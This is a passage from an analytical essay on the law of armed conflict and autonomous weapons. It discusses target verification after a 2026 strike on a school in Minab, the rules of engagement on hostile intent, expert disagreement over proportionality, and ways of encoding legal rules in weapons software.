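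According to a later report, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The warnings reportedly appeared in the software that staff used to develop targets. The Los Angeles Times reported, according to The Decoder, that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the note and the systems involved did not exchange data.

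AI's role is disputed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials acknowledge the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support program, to identify priority targets in the campaign. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that people with knowledge of the case blamed human error. It added that the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base at Minab was a known, fixed site. In September, Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the unreleased review, listed over-reliance on AI as one of several causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery and staffing cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises these findings, but its headline goes well beyond them. Palantir, which makes Maven,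 says there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026).

President Trump at first blamed Iran. He later said he was not certain who was responsible, and then that he would accept the result of the inquiry, according to Hürriyet Daily News. As of June the government had said only that the attack was "correlated" with American strikes on the neighbouring base. The head of Central Command had told Congress in May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). An official later attributed the delay to failures that went back years and had several layers, according to Egypt Independent. In October Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to withhold the findings until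 after the midterm elections. The Pentagon had still not released them on 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

If the leaks are accurate, the staff failed at the second of Sari's four parts, the assessment of reliability. They had information about the building and had identified exactly which one they meant, but the information was at least ten years old, so the legal characterisation based on it was wrong. A cruise missile flies to coordinates people chose in advance and does not scan for signs of a playground, so nothing during the flight would have exposed the mistake.

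An outdated file does not by itself prove a violation, because the law requires only feasible efforts. In this case, though, the check seems to have taken little effort. Reuters found, and Semafor repeats, that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Staff who skip such a check because nobody has warned them may have a defence. It is much harder to see one for officials who ignored a warning to save time, particularly when the target was a fixed building on the opening day of a war their own side had started.

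### Dividing verification between people and weapons

People chose the target at Minab, whereas an autonomous weapon does part of the verification itself. Sari does not think any deployed weapon can yet carry out the whole cycle from discovery to attack, even though a UN panel described Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions, used in Libya in 2020, as having a "fire, forget and find" capability. The realistic cases are weapons that search for members of a class of targets that people have chosen beforehand. He works through two such cases, each based on a real product.

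The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition that operators program to fly to an area and circle there to detect radar. It compares any signal it detects with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars, and dives if they match. The SPICE-250 is an Israeli guided bomb with automatic target recognition. In normal use, the crew chooses a type of target and assigns a specific target to each bomb before release. The manufacturer lets the user's policy and ROE determine whether a bomb that cannot find its target may attack something else. Sari imagines a more independent version that searches an area for both mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns without being given their locations.

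| Part of verification | Harpy | Weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the radar library. The weapon listens for emissions. | People build the target profiles. The weapon searches with a camera. |
| Assessing reliability | People set the required level of confidence. The weapon tests the signal against the library. | People set the required level of confidence. The weapon tests the image against features it has learned. |
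| Characterising in law | People do this before launch, for the class "hostile air-defence radar". | People do this before launch, for each class of target. |
| Fixing the individual target | The weapon does this and dives at once. | The weapon does this after ranking the candidates, and then tracks its choice until impact. |

The division looks much the same in both columns, but the second weapon has a harder task. A hostile radar signal is close to being what makes the emitter a military objective, so little is left to judge once a Harpy has matched the signal correctly. The camera-guided weapon has to rely on substitutes such as outline and proportions, which a crane or a combine harvester might share, and it has to keep tracking the right vehicle as it approaches. If it adjusts its own profiles as it learns, it also begins to alter the legal characterisation that people made before launch.

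### When verification has to be complete

In the ICRC's view, machines may carry out technical tasks, but the law requires a person to determine whether an attack is lawful. Because an autonomous weapon by definition acts without people once activated, the ICRC demands that users judge every possible strike at activation. It also points to the 1996 protocol on mines, under which several rules that normally govern attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

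Sari objects that the technical and legal tasks overlap, because a weapon that matches an image to a profile at a set level of confidence is already gathering information and assessing its reliability, which are parts of the legal duty. He also argues that nobody can verify an object before it has been found, so if only people may verify, and they must finish before launch, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful. Some scholars accept this conclusion, but the ICRC doesn't, since it proposes to restrict most such weapons and ban only some. Sari concludes instead that nothing in Article 57 prevents a machine from carrying out part of the verification after launch, if it does so well enough.

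The duty to cancel or suspend an attack tests both positions well, because it applies when the facts turn out differently from what the attacker expected. It fits the ICRC's position in one respect, because if the attack begins at activation, the duty covers the whole time the munition is searching. The ICRC therefore wants users to be able to watch the weapon, intervene and switch it off. If they cannot, it wants the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself.

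But the ICRC also holds that instructions given in advance are not a sufficient precaution on their own, and that users must keep collecting information during the attack as far as they can. This fits its view of activation only if the judgement made then is a forecast, which later facts may overturn. In that case, some verification remains to be done after launch, as Sari maintains.

The treaty's wording creates a problem for Sari's own position. The duty to cancel an attack arises only once its unlawfulness "becomes apparent". If nobody is watching and the software has no category for a minibus, the camera may record one without its becoming apparent to anyone that civilians have arrived. The Harpy breaks off if the radar it is attacking stops transmitting, but it does so because it has lost its signal. A silent radar is still a military objective, and the manufacturer's description mentions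 no similar response to a bus parked beside a radar that is still transmitting. Sari accepts that a weapon must be able to do what its users leave to it, hand the decision back to a person with the necessary information, or disengage. This is a demanding requirement for any weapon that hunts vehicles on roads.

In practice the two sides differ most over speed. Suppose the target is a launcher that will drive off in thirty seconds, and a person would need forty to check it. Sari would allow the commander to leave the check to the machine if it can verify the target adequately and the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. The ICRC replies that choosing a fast weapon does not excuse the attacker from a precaution that another weapon would have allowed, so the attacker might have to use the other weapon even if it is slower. Sari's account fits the text of Article 57 better,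 because the treaty requires verification of the actual target. The ICRC's warning is still important, because if choosing a fast weapon were an excuse, an army could make human checks unfeasible by buying weapons too fast for them.

Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, uses a method close to the ICRC's but does not adopt its conclusion. In Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), he imagines a munition that recognises 99 percent of armoured vehicles but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. On a road with twenty school buses for every armoured vehicle, it would select about two buses for each armoured vehicle. Trumbull would launch it at night, when the buses are empty, keep it at least 500 feet from any school, and fit a smaller warhead where civilians live near the target. People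 make these decisions before activation, and they reduce the uncertainty considerably. He stresses that the law has never demanded certainty, since circumstances can also change while an ordinary long-range missile is in the air. But a 500-foot limit protects only schools that are marked on the map, and the problem at Minab was apparently the map itself.

### Hostile acts and hostile intent

Positive identification establishes what something is, but ROE on self-defence depend on what someone is doing or is about to do. The American standing rules of 2005, which are partly public, define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property that it has designated for protection. They define hostile intent as the threat of imminent use of force. "Imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous, and personnel at any level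 may judge whether a threat is imminent from the facts they know at the time. In a war, units usually also have a separate permission to attack members of an enemy force that a competent authority has declared hostile. They may attack as soon as they have identified those members, without waiting for a hostile act or signs of hostile intent.

A finding of hostile intent answers only the question under the ROE, since the LOAC rules on attacks cover defensive fire too.

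No sensor can detect an intention, so people have to infer it from behaviour. The San Remo handbook gives examples of conduct that may show hostile intent, depending on the circumstances, such as aiming a weapon, closing to within firing range, flying an attack profile, illuminating a ship with radar, or ignoring warnings. Each can have an innocent explanation. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which had been fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf, saw an aircraft approaching from Iran. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings, and crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. The captain inferred an attack and shot it down. It was Iran Air Flight 655, on a scheduled route, and all 290 people aboard died. The ship's own recorded data showed that the airliner had been climbing, and most of the warnings had gone out on a military frequency that its pilots had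 no reason to monitor.

Waiting for clearer evidence is also risky, because the clearest evidence of hostile intent is often the first shot. ROE therefore have to allow force based on an inference, and the more broadly they define "imminent", the weaker that inference can be. A machine would have to infer intent from much the same signs as the crew of the *Vincennes* did, though it would be less likely to misread the aircraft's altitude.

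American policy became more permissive in 2025, at least in part. In February, CBS News reported that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had relaxed the limits on air strikes and raids outside conventional battlefields, giving commanders more authority and widening the range of people they could target. In a speech to senior officers at Quantico on 30 September, he promised an end to "overbearing rules of engagement". Neither step shows that the definitions of hostile act and hostile intent have changed. The speech was not an order, and the United States has not published the ROE for its 2026 campaign against Iran. The 2005 text remains the best public guide to the American definitions, but forces in the field may well have wider permissions than it suggests.

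### A truck at a bridge

An invented case raises these questions together, and later sections return to it. An army is using a system of drones and loitering munitions to search a valley road for trucks carrying enemy rockets. The target profile describes a six-wheeled flatbed truck, a type that both the enemy's army and local builders use. The ROE permit attacks on rocket trucks after positive identification, but only a higher headquarters may approve an attack that is likely to damage the valley's only bridge or harm civilians. The army has a camp six kilometres away, within range of the rockets.

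At minute 0, a truck that matches the profile stops at the bridge. The legal question is whether this particular truck is a military objective. The match is evidence of the truck's type, but its status depends on its use. The ICRC gives a similar warning about weapons that look for utility trucks converted by soldiers, since fleeing civilians may be driving trucks of the same shape. Even a civilian vehicle that the enemy has requisitioned to carry troops is a military objective only while it serves that purpose. Under the ROE, the questions are whether a match counts as positive identification and whether a strike here would damage the bridge and so need approval from higher headquarters.

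At minute 4 two people get out and unload long tubes, which could be rockets, drainage pipes or scaffolding for repairs to the bridge. If they are rockets, the truck has been contributing to military action, but the military advantage of destroying it falls with every tube they unload. The better target may now be the stack of tubes on the ground, which the profile does not describe. The legal assessment must also cover the two people, who may be soldiers, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, or a road crew.

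The ROE question at minute 4 is whether unloading the tubes shows hostile intent. That depends on whether the pair are pointing the tubes towards the camp, whether they have anything to launch them from, and how soon they could fire. The answer may determine who can give permission. Under rules like the American ones, commanders always keep the right to defend their units, so a local officer who finds hostile intent could act without waiting for higher headquarters, but one who sees only a possible rocket truck would have to ask.

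At minute 9 a minibus halts beside the truck. The attacker must now reassess proportionality and reconsider precautions, such as waiting until the minibus leaves or using a smaller weapon. If a munition is already on its way, the duty to cancel or suspend the attack applies. The law presumes that the passengers are civilians unless there is good evidence that they are not. Because civilians are likely to be present, the ROE require the higher headquarters to make the decision. In some operations, the ROE also set a number of expected civilian deaths above which only a senior commander may approve a strike. If the pair are about to fire on the camp, the officer on the spot has a stronger reason to act than five minutes earlier, but the risk to the passengers is also a stronger reason to hold back.

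The minibus may also change how to interpret what happened before it arrived. If its passengers get out and help carry the tubes, they may be a rocket team. If the driver sounds the horn and waves at the truck to move, he is probably just trying to cross. The two people would then look more like a road crew than they did at minute 4, because they are blocking a bridge in daylight and don't seem to mind who sees them.

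Suppose an officer cleared the truck at minute 5, and a munition left at minute 8 to arrive at minute 10. The clearance rested on good evidence and was sound at the time, but it did not account for the minibus. The ICRC would have kept such trucks out of the target profile, because they are not military objectives by nature. On Sari's analysis, the system could send its pictures back to a person, weigh the harm itself, or break off. He thinks current AI cannot make the value judgements that weighing requires, and that consulting a person would take time. In this case, less than a minute is available. Breaking off requires the least from the technology, but it makes the weapon much less useful, and an enemy who noticed the pattern could protect every launcher by parking a minibus beside it. The software would also have to recognise the minibus as a sign of civilians, from above and perhaps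 in poor light, while the munition could still turn away.

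## Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

If the truck is carrying rockets, it is a military objective. Even if the software at the bridge recognises the minibus in time, the attacker still has to decide whether the expected harm to its civilian passengers would be excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying the truck.

### What counts on each side

In June 2016 the ICRC and Université Laval gathered about twenty specialists in Quebec to discuss how to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* records the debate without naming the speakers or committing the ICRC to their views.

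Nearly all the experts held that every civilian life counts the same, whatever the person's age, role or allegiance. One wanted an exception for medical staff, because they save other civilians. Objects count according to their usefulness to civilians, so a school counts for more than a shop, and a block where six families live counts for more than the same block with two. The experts agreed that life ranks above property, but disagreed on whether property damage could ever outweigh a single death. Mental harm, displacement and economic loss are also contested, as are later effects, such as illness after a strike on a power station stops the water pumps.

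Military advantage depends much more on circumstances than civilian harm does. The advantage of killing an armed group's leader depends on how his death would affect the group's future operations and how easily the group could replace him, not on what he did in the past. Killing two snipers brings less advantage if the soldiers they are shooting at are in an armoured vehicle. An attacker may therefore lawfully cause more civilian harm to destroy a tank in one war than to destroy an identical tank in another, even though civilian lives carry the same weight in both.

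Attackers have to forecast both civilian harm and military advantage, and some lawyers argue that they should weigh the size of each together with its likelihood. They might then have to compare a small but almost certain advantage with a much greater harm that will probably not happen.

Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal described the comparison as one between "unlike quantities and values". In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the political scientist Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan says that converting military value into a permitted number of deaths would require multiplying by a coefficient, and "nobody can actually say what this number should be".

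The comparison is easier when a strike would stop an attack on civilians, because lives are then at stake on both sides. The Israeli jurist Mordechai Kremnitzer wants commanders to translate military advantage into lives saved wherever they can. This is sensible when the target is a rocket crew about to fire on a town. It helps much less when the target is an enemy headquarters, because nobody can confidently estimate how many lives destroying it would save. Even with the rocket crew, someone has to decide how many bystanders may die to save ten other people.

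The word "excessive" gives little guidance. According to one of the Quebec experts, the Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven suggested it when the treaty's negotiators wanted an alternative to "proportionate", and they accepted it without much discussion. The Statute of the International Criminal Court sets a higher threshold for the war crime, which requires harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall advantage. An attack can therefore breach LOAC without being a crime the court could punish.

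### The reasonable military commander

The committee on the NATO bombing doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would assign the same values to civilian harm and military advantage. It also expected commanders from different armed forces to disagree in close cases. So it left the judgement to the "reasonable military commander", and lawyers have used that standard ever since. They ask whether a competent officer acting in good faith could have reached the decision on the information reasonably available at the time.

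Commanders and investigators both apply the proportionality standard. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, distinguish the commander's decision, made under uncertainty before the attack, from the investigator's assessment afterwards. The investigator knows how many people died but must judge the decision only on what the commander could have known.

What is reasonable also depends on the situation. Gillard (2018), writing for the London institute Chatham House, points out that proportionality applies to every attack, whether planned for weeks or ordered during combat, but the information reasonably available varies greatly. Soldiers in an ambushed vehicle may be unable to raise their heads to look for civilians. The operations centre they call for artillery support can at least check whether the shells would land in a populated area or near an object on a no-strike list.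 Senior officers usually have more information than junior ones, so more is expected of them. Inexperience may protect an untrained officer from conviction, but it does not excuse the army that put him in charge of such decisions.

The experts in Quebec disagreed about how far all this restrains a commander. One thought the standard remained inherently subjective, however honest the officer was. Another objected that the law cannot simply tell people to decide subjectively, and that armed forces don't train them to. Officers work through practice scenarios, consult lawyers and follow set procedures, which should make their decisions more alike. A third compared commanders with judges, who also have to be reasonable but have to show it in applying criteria that the law supplies, whereas a commander has very little to apply if reasonableness is the only criterion.

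In one case the participants discussed, a strike on a house was expected to kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, then leader of the Islamic State group, along with two junior commanders and about 15 civilians, and to damage a nearby school. The expert who analysed the case found no clear answer. Most participants accepted this because they thought the law can work while leaving commanders a margin within which opposite decisions are both reasonable.

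### Estimating harm and limiting it

Before a planned strike, staff forecast the civilian harm it would cause, a step called collateral damage estimation. They consider the weapon, such as how far its blast and fragments reach, and the surroundings, such as how solid the buildings are and how many people are likely to be inside at that hour. The 2009 version of the American procedure, which later became public, has five levels. If the first checks show civilians or civilian objects at risk, staff look at smaller weapons, different fuses or other directions of attack, and at the last level they estimate casualties. The procedure does not account for unpredictable passers-by, such as people in cars on a nearby road. An estimate made for the truck at minute 5 would therefore have left out the minibus that arrived at minute 9.

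Suppose a new estimate includes the minibus and puts the expected deaths at four with the munition already in the air and one with a smaller munition. This helps the officer in charge, who now knows that a less harmful weapon may be available and roughly how many deaths to expect from each. But the estimate cannot show whether four deaths, or one, would be excessive, because the procedure does not measure military advantage. The estimate would be the same whether the rockets were about to hit a crowded camp or the truck had broken down and the enemy had abandoned it with two damaged rockets on board, even though the military advantage of the strike would differ.

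Staff should use the results of earlier strikes to improve their forecasts. If assessments show that a weapon regularly does more damage than staff predicted, they have to expect more damage next time.

Some ROE require an officer to obtain higher approval for strikes expected to cause more than a set number of civilian casualties, and that limit has varied widely. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting analyst, has said that the limit for the 2003 invasion of Iraq was 30 expected civilian deaths, and that strikes expected to reach it went to the defence secretary or the president. By 2016, according to the experts in Quebec, such limits had fallen from double to single digits in recent conflicts, and sometimes to zero, with an exception for troops under fire. But The New York Times reported in 2024 that an Israeli order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that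 risked killing up to 20 civilians.

Sending a decision up to a senior commander brings in people with more experience, information and staff. It also takes the decision away from those who have spent days tracking a target and would hate to let it go. But the senior commander still has to judge whether the harm is "excessive" with no better definition of the word than the junior commander had.

A casualty limit determines which strikes need higher approval, not which strikes are lawful. With a limit of 20, an officer could approve a strike expected to kill 15 civilians and one rifleman without asking anyone, even though it would almost certainly be unlawful. If the limit were zero, he would have to ask before approving a strike expected to kill one civilian and stop a major offensive, even though it would very probably be lawful. Limits can also shift missions between allies. In some coalitions,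 a country without such a procedure has carried out a mission that its partner would have needed higher approval to fly.

### Asking experts for a number

If the reasonable commander is a workable standard, trained people should give roughly similar answers to the same case. *Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 1,483 people: 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 broadly representative US citizens. The detailed figures are in an earlier Hebrew report on the same experiment, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019).

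Participants read about a war in which country B has invaded country A without justification, to annex a large part of A's territory. After two weeks both sides have suffered heavy losses, and A has slowed the invasion but not driven it back. In one scenario, A can bomb B's main military headquarters, which would considerably damage B's ability to run the war. In the other, A can bomb a relatively small air base, one of three that B uses, which would reduce air strikes in the area. Both targets are close to densely populated neighbourhoods, and the opportunity will probably be gone tomorrow. The researchers told participants that A had no less harmful way to gain the same advantage.

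Each person read both scenarios and first judged whether the target was legitimate, leaving civilian harm aside. About 90 percent of the academics and over 94 percent of the officers accepted each target, compared with 70 to 74 percent of the public. Those who accepted a target could then permit the attack only if it put no civilian at risk, permit it almost regardless of how many civilians would die, name the highest acceptable number of civilian deaths, or reply that they could not give a reasoned answer.

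The academics and officers chose the two extremes less often than the public did, which suggests that they understood the principle. The table gives the answers of those who named a number. The range in brackets covers the middle half of the answers.

| Highest acceptable number of civilian deaths | Academics | Officers | US public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters: median (middle half) | 125 (50–500) | 50 (30–200) | 47.5 (10–100) |
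| Air base: median (middle half) | 50 (15–100) | 50 (20–100) | 40 (12–100) |

The researchers mainly tested for convergence, meaning how closely people within a group agreed, and none of the three groups converged. For the headquarters, the academics' 75th percentile answer was ten times their 25th percentile answer. Even their 40th and 60th percentile answers differed by 100 deaths, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy*. A few enormous answers make the averages useless. The officers' average for the headquarters was 11,448, while their median was 50.

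Nationality explained some of the disagreement, but academic discipline and combat experience did not. American academics and officers tended to accept more deaths than their foreign counterparts and agreed less among themselves. The researchers proposed a lenient standard, under which a group agrees adequately if the spread of the middle half of its answers is no greater than its median answer. No group met this standard, and the ratio of spread to median ranged from 1.15 for non-American academics judging the headquarters to 5.43 for American officers judging the same target.

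The experts did better on sensitivity to relevant factors. On average, academics and officers who gave numbers for both targets accepted significantly more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the principle implies. The public did not distinguish significantly between the two. The officers' median was 50 for both targets, however, so their sensitivity appears only in individual comparisons and in the higher answers.

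To test resistance to bias, the researchers varied three things that should make no difference. They changed the order of the scenarios, described the attack as either past or still to come, and told some participants that about 30 civilians would die or had died. They concluded that these factors swayed the academics and the public but not the officers. The evidence for this is weak, because none of the three effects in the report's appendix is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level in any group.

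The samples behind the table are also much smaller than the headline numbers. Only 66 academics and 99 officers gave a figure for the headquarters, and 69 academics and 99 officers gave one for the air base. An academic who thinks the law forbids naming a number in advance would not appear in the table.

### Lawyers and their politics

*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, 2016) reports a 2013 experiment in which 331 Israeli lawyers, legal academics and master's students in law each read one of 16 versions of a plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza. Each version paired one of four purposes, ranging from punishment to stopping a severe attack by senior operatives, with one of four levels of danger to people's rights. Participants answered four yes-or-no questions about the plan and rated its proportionality from 1 to 6.

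This case differs from the two-country war in the form of the answer, and also because the conflict was real and was the participants' own. In a 2006 judgment on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court had also required more than LOAC's comparison of harm and advantage, including a worthy goal and the absence of a less harmful alternative. The researchers measured both tests and found similar patterns.

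Some facts affected the lawyers' judgments more than others. Changing the purpose from punishment to prevention made them 20 percentage points more likely to find the plan proportionate, and moving the targeted car out of a built-up area added about 24 points. Telling them that the attack to be prevented would be severe made no measurable difference, which is odd because severity directly affects the operation's value.

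The lawyers' judgments also varied with their politics. Even excluding the most extreme respondents on either side, hawks judged a given plan proportionate 90.9 percent of the time, centrists 78.1 percent and doves 52.1 percent. Hawks and doves adjusted to the facts in much the same way but from different baselines. This is a correlation, since politics cannot be randomly assigned, but the gap is as large as the effect of any single fact in the plan.

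No direct replication with academics or officers seems to have appeared. The closest later work is *Left-Right Ideological Differences in Moral Judgments* by Elad-Strenger, Statman and Kessler, which covers six studies with members of the public in Israel and the United States. Most used a similar story about an enemy headquarters in a populated area. *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people on the right accepted more civilian deaths than people on the left, whether the enemy was real or invented. The gap persisted in a study run at the outbreak of the Israel–Hamas war in 2023. In another study, changing what participants believed their political allies thought did not change their own answers. These studies support the finding about politics, but they don't show how much trained officers disagree.

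### How much the disagreement matters

Commanders rarely have to name a maximum number of deaths. Their staff give them an estimate for a particular strike, and they approve or refuse the strike, with lawyers, analysts and weapons specialists available to advise them. The participants in the two-country experiment had only a short text, with nobody to consult, and had to imagine how much losing its headquarters would hurt country B. In a reply printed with the Hebrew report, Kremnitzer attributes part of the spread in their answers to differing estimates of military advantage, along with the vagueness of the rule and conflicting moral intuitions.

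Better information and joint training would probably narrow the range of answers. The experts in Quebec, who met before the study appeared, had found that officers who work through scenarios together develop common standards. But more information about the headquarters would not establish how to weigh its military value against civilian harm. Shared training mainly produces agreement within one force, and some of the same experts had seen different armed forces give radically different answers to the same scenario.

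Another reply is that the law may be meant to allow a range of answers. The officers' figures look less chaotic when read as yes-or-no decisions. About three quarters of those who gave a number would have allowed an attack on the headquarters expected to kill 30 civilians, and about three quarters would have refused one expected to kill 250, with more disagreement over the cases in between. Statman and colleagues accept that experts can recognise extreme cases, and that the treaty's drafters may have had only those in mind, but they object that most real attacks fall between the extremes. With a range as wide as 30 to 200 deaths, the safety of people living near a headquarters depends heavily on which officer is on duty.

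By contrast, the Israeli jurist Amichai Cohen thinks the drafters left "excessive" vague on purpose, and that civilians get their real protection from precautions such as gathering intelligence, planning to reduce harm, giving warnings and investigating afterwards. He notes that in the few cases where international courts have convicted anyone of violating proportionality, the attackers had also failed to take precautions. These duties are much easier to check than a balance of values, but they don't settle whether a commander should attack if he has taken every precaution and still expects 300 deaths.

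For doubtful cases, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan tentatively suggest that states hold back unless their existence is threatened. *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), a later and more philosophical work by members of the research team, proposes viewing the principle through virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character behind it. One would then focus more on whether the commander decided as a just and humane officer would, taking the lives at risk seriously, than on whether he arrived at the right number. This suits a standard that already refers to a kind of person. It could expose an officer who never thought about the people living nearby, but two conscientious officers might still reach figures as far apart as 50 and 500.

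Software has no character to assess, and its developers need examples of right and wrong answers to train or test it. Suppose they ask experts about an attack on the headquarters that would kill 100 civilians. Going by the medians, at least half the academics who gave a number would allow it and at least half the officers would forbid it, so a majority vote could label the attack lawful or unlawful depending on which group the developers asked. Averaging would be worse, because the officers have a far higher average than the academics but a far lower median. Developers can still catch some clear errors, such as a program that accepts more deaths for the air base than for the headquarters. Disputed cases often have no single correct answer, and a perfect score on them means only that the program agrees with the people who wrote the answers.

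## Putting the rules into a machine

Developers face fewer disputed cases if they leave the machine less to interpret. They can settle the legal questions beforehand and confine the weapon to targets and places where the answers should still hold. They can also write the rules in a formal language, train a classifier on examples, or give a language model the text of the ROE to interpret. Each method leaves more interpretation to the machine than the one before, and a single system may combine several.

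### Limits on target, place and time

The ICRC wants a treaty to limit what autonomous weapons may attack, how long and over how large an area they may operate, and how many strikes they may make. The treaty would also confine them to situations where no civilians are present. Under such limits, lawyers and commanders apply the law before launch, and hardly any of it has to be put into the machine. Suppose a munition may attack only one type of naval radar, inside a marked stretch of sea, for forty minutes. It has to compare a signal with a library of radar signals, its position with the boundary, and the elapsed time with the limit.

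Weapons treaties have used built-in limits before. A 1907 convention on sea mines required certain mines to become harmless once the people who laid them lost control of them. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition can detect and engage a single target and destroy or deactivate itself electronically. Inspectors can test for such features without deciding what "excessive" means.

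A limit works only if the forecast behind it is right. An officer may be confident that no fishing boat will enter the area within forty minutes, but can hardly be as confident about nine hours, which is how long Israel's Harpy NG can stay in the air, according to a source that the American law professor Eric Talbot Jensen quotes in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020). Strict limits also keep the weapon out of many of the places where armies fight. They would rule out the munition at the valley bridge, because civilians use the road. The ICRC would consider that a success, but the commander of the camp within rocket range might be left with only a cruder weapon.

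### Rules written in logic

Programmers write an explicit rule as a set of conditions and a conclusion, and the machine checks whether the conditions hold. The best-known early design is the "ethical governor", which the American roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues described in 2009. It sits between the part of a robot that plans an attack and the weapon, and blocks lethal action that would break constraints taken from LOAC and the ROE.

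*Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) applies explicit constraints to whole missions. It represents a mission as a chart of goals, such as searching an area and then taking a sample. The robot leaves a goal when it succeeds, when it fails permanently, or when it detects that continuing would break a constraint. A constraint can require the robot to consult a human commander before using lethal force. Because the chart is written in a formal language, software can prove before launch that no path through it breaks a constraint.

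The proof assumes that the robot can recognise an imminent breach, as Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge. Good navigation is enough to do this for a rule against entering a marked zone, but for a rule against attacking civilians, recognising a breach is nearly all of the difficulty.

Exceptions need a more flexible logic, because in classical logic a general rule and its exception contradict each other. Defeasible deontic logic solves this by ranking the rules. "Deontic" means that the logic deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions. A defeasible rule holds unless a stronger rule that also applies overrides it. Suppose the ROE for the valley forbid attacks on vehicles on the bridge, except when the enemy is firing from the vehicle at the camp:

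- Rule 1: if a vehicle is on the bridge, attacking it is forbidden.
- Rule 2: if a vehicle is on the bridge and the enemy is firing from it at the camp, attacking it is permitted.
- Ranking: rule 2 is stronger than rule 1.

When a truck stops on the bridge, only rule 1 applies, so the program concludes that the ROE forbid an attack. If rockets fly from the truck towards the camp, both rules apply and their conclusions conflict. The program then uses the ranking to conclude that the ROE permit an attack. If the drafters had forgotten the ranking, neither conclusion would follow, and somebody would have to decide what the weapon does.

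The logic also has strict rules, which no other rule can override. These suit legal limits, such as the ban on attacking civilians who take no part in the fighting, because ROE cannot loosen them. The logic can also impose duties that apply after a breach, such as requiring a drone that has strayed into a forbidden zone to leave it.

Officers can read rules like these, change one without retraining anything, and see afterwards which rule produced a decision. But the program still has to detect from its sensors that a truck is on the bridge, and engineers have to decide what counts as "on". In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) measured how much the detection and the definition each matter, using a non-military simulation. A robot arm pushed a cube across a nine-square board. One rule put the centre square off limits, and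 a stronger rule allowed the cube there when a sign turned green. The program predicted where each push would leave the cube and discarded pushes that would break a rule.

Over 400 runs, the robot complied 64.7 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent for a version that ignored the rules. When it had the cube's true position instead of an estimate from camera images, it complied in 93 percent of runs, so most of the failures came from perception. Without the true position, adding a four-centimetre safety margin around the cube raised compliance to 88.7 percent. The errors also triggered duties that did not apply. A rule requiring the robot to push the cube back out of the centre took effect 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre.

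The wording of the rule mattered even more. "Not in the centre square" can apply to the cube's midpoint or to every part of it, and to where it comes to rest or to its whole path. Waldner and colleagues scored the same runs on different readings of that one rule and found 97.8 percent compliance on the loosest and 65.5 percent on the strictest. Engineers noticed the ambiguity only when they built the environment and had to enforce the rule. A rule about trucks "on the bridge" would raise the same question if a truck stopped with its rear wheels on the approach road.

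Engineers who work on automated driving have met this difficulty too. In *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022) wrote that many challenges in formalising legal rules remained unsolved despite long research. One paper in their volume, on German traffic law, describes a "congruence problem", in which engineers have to make sure that the system's interpretation of a rule matches the legal one. Traffic engineers can look up how courts have applied a rule, which is much harder for LOAC.

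As of 2026, the main obstacle is supplying the logic with correct facts and settled meanings, not the logic itself. In the cube experiment, the legal reasoning took about 0.017 seconds per decision, while planning each push took 12.5 seconds.

### Rules with degrees

Some researchers deal with vague words by letting a condition be partly true. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) uses the example of a care robot that must open the curtains on request unless the user is undressed. If she is highly distressed, it must open them even then. The paper turns the "unless" clauses into if-then-else steps, because logicians read "unless" in more than one way. It then scores the vague terms from 0 to 1. Trousers count 0.5 towards being dressed and a T-shirt 0.4, and the user sets the threshold, which is 0.8 in this example. Trousers and a T-shirt together pass, but one sock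 and a hat, at 0.23, do not.

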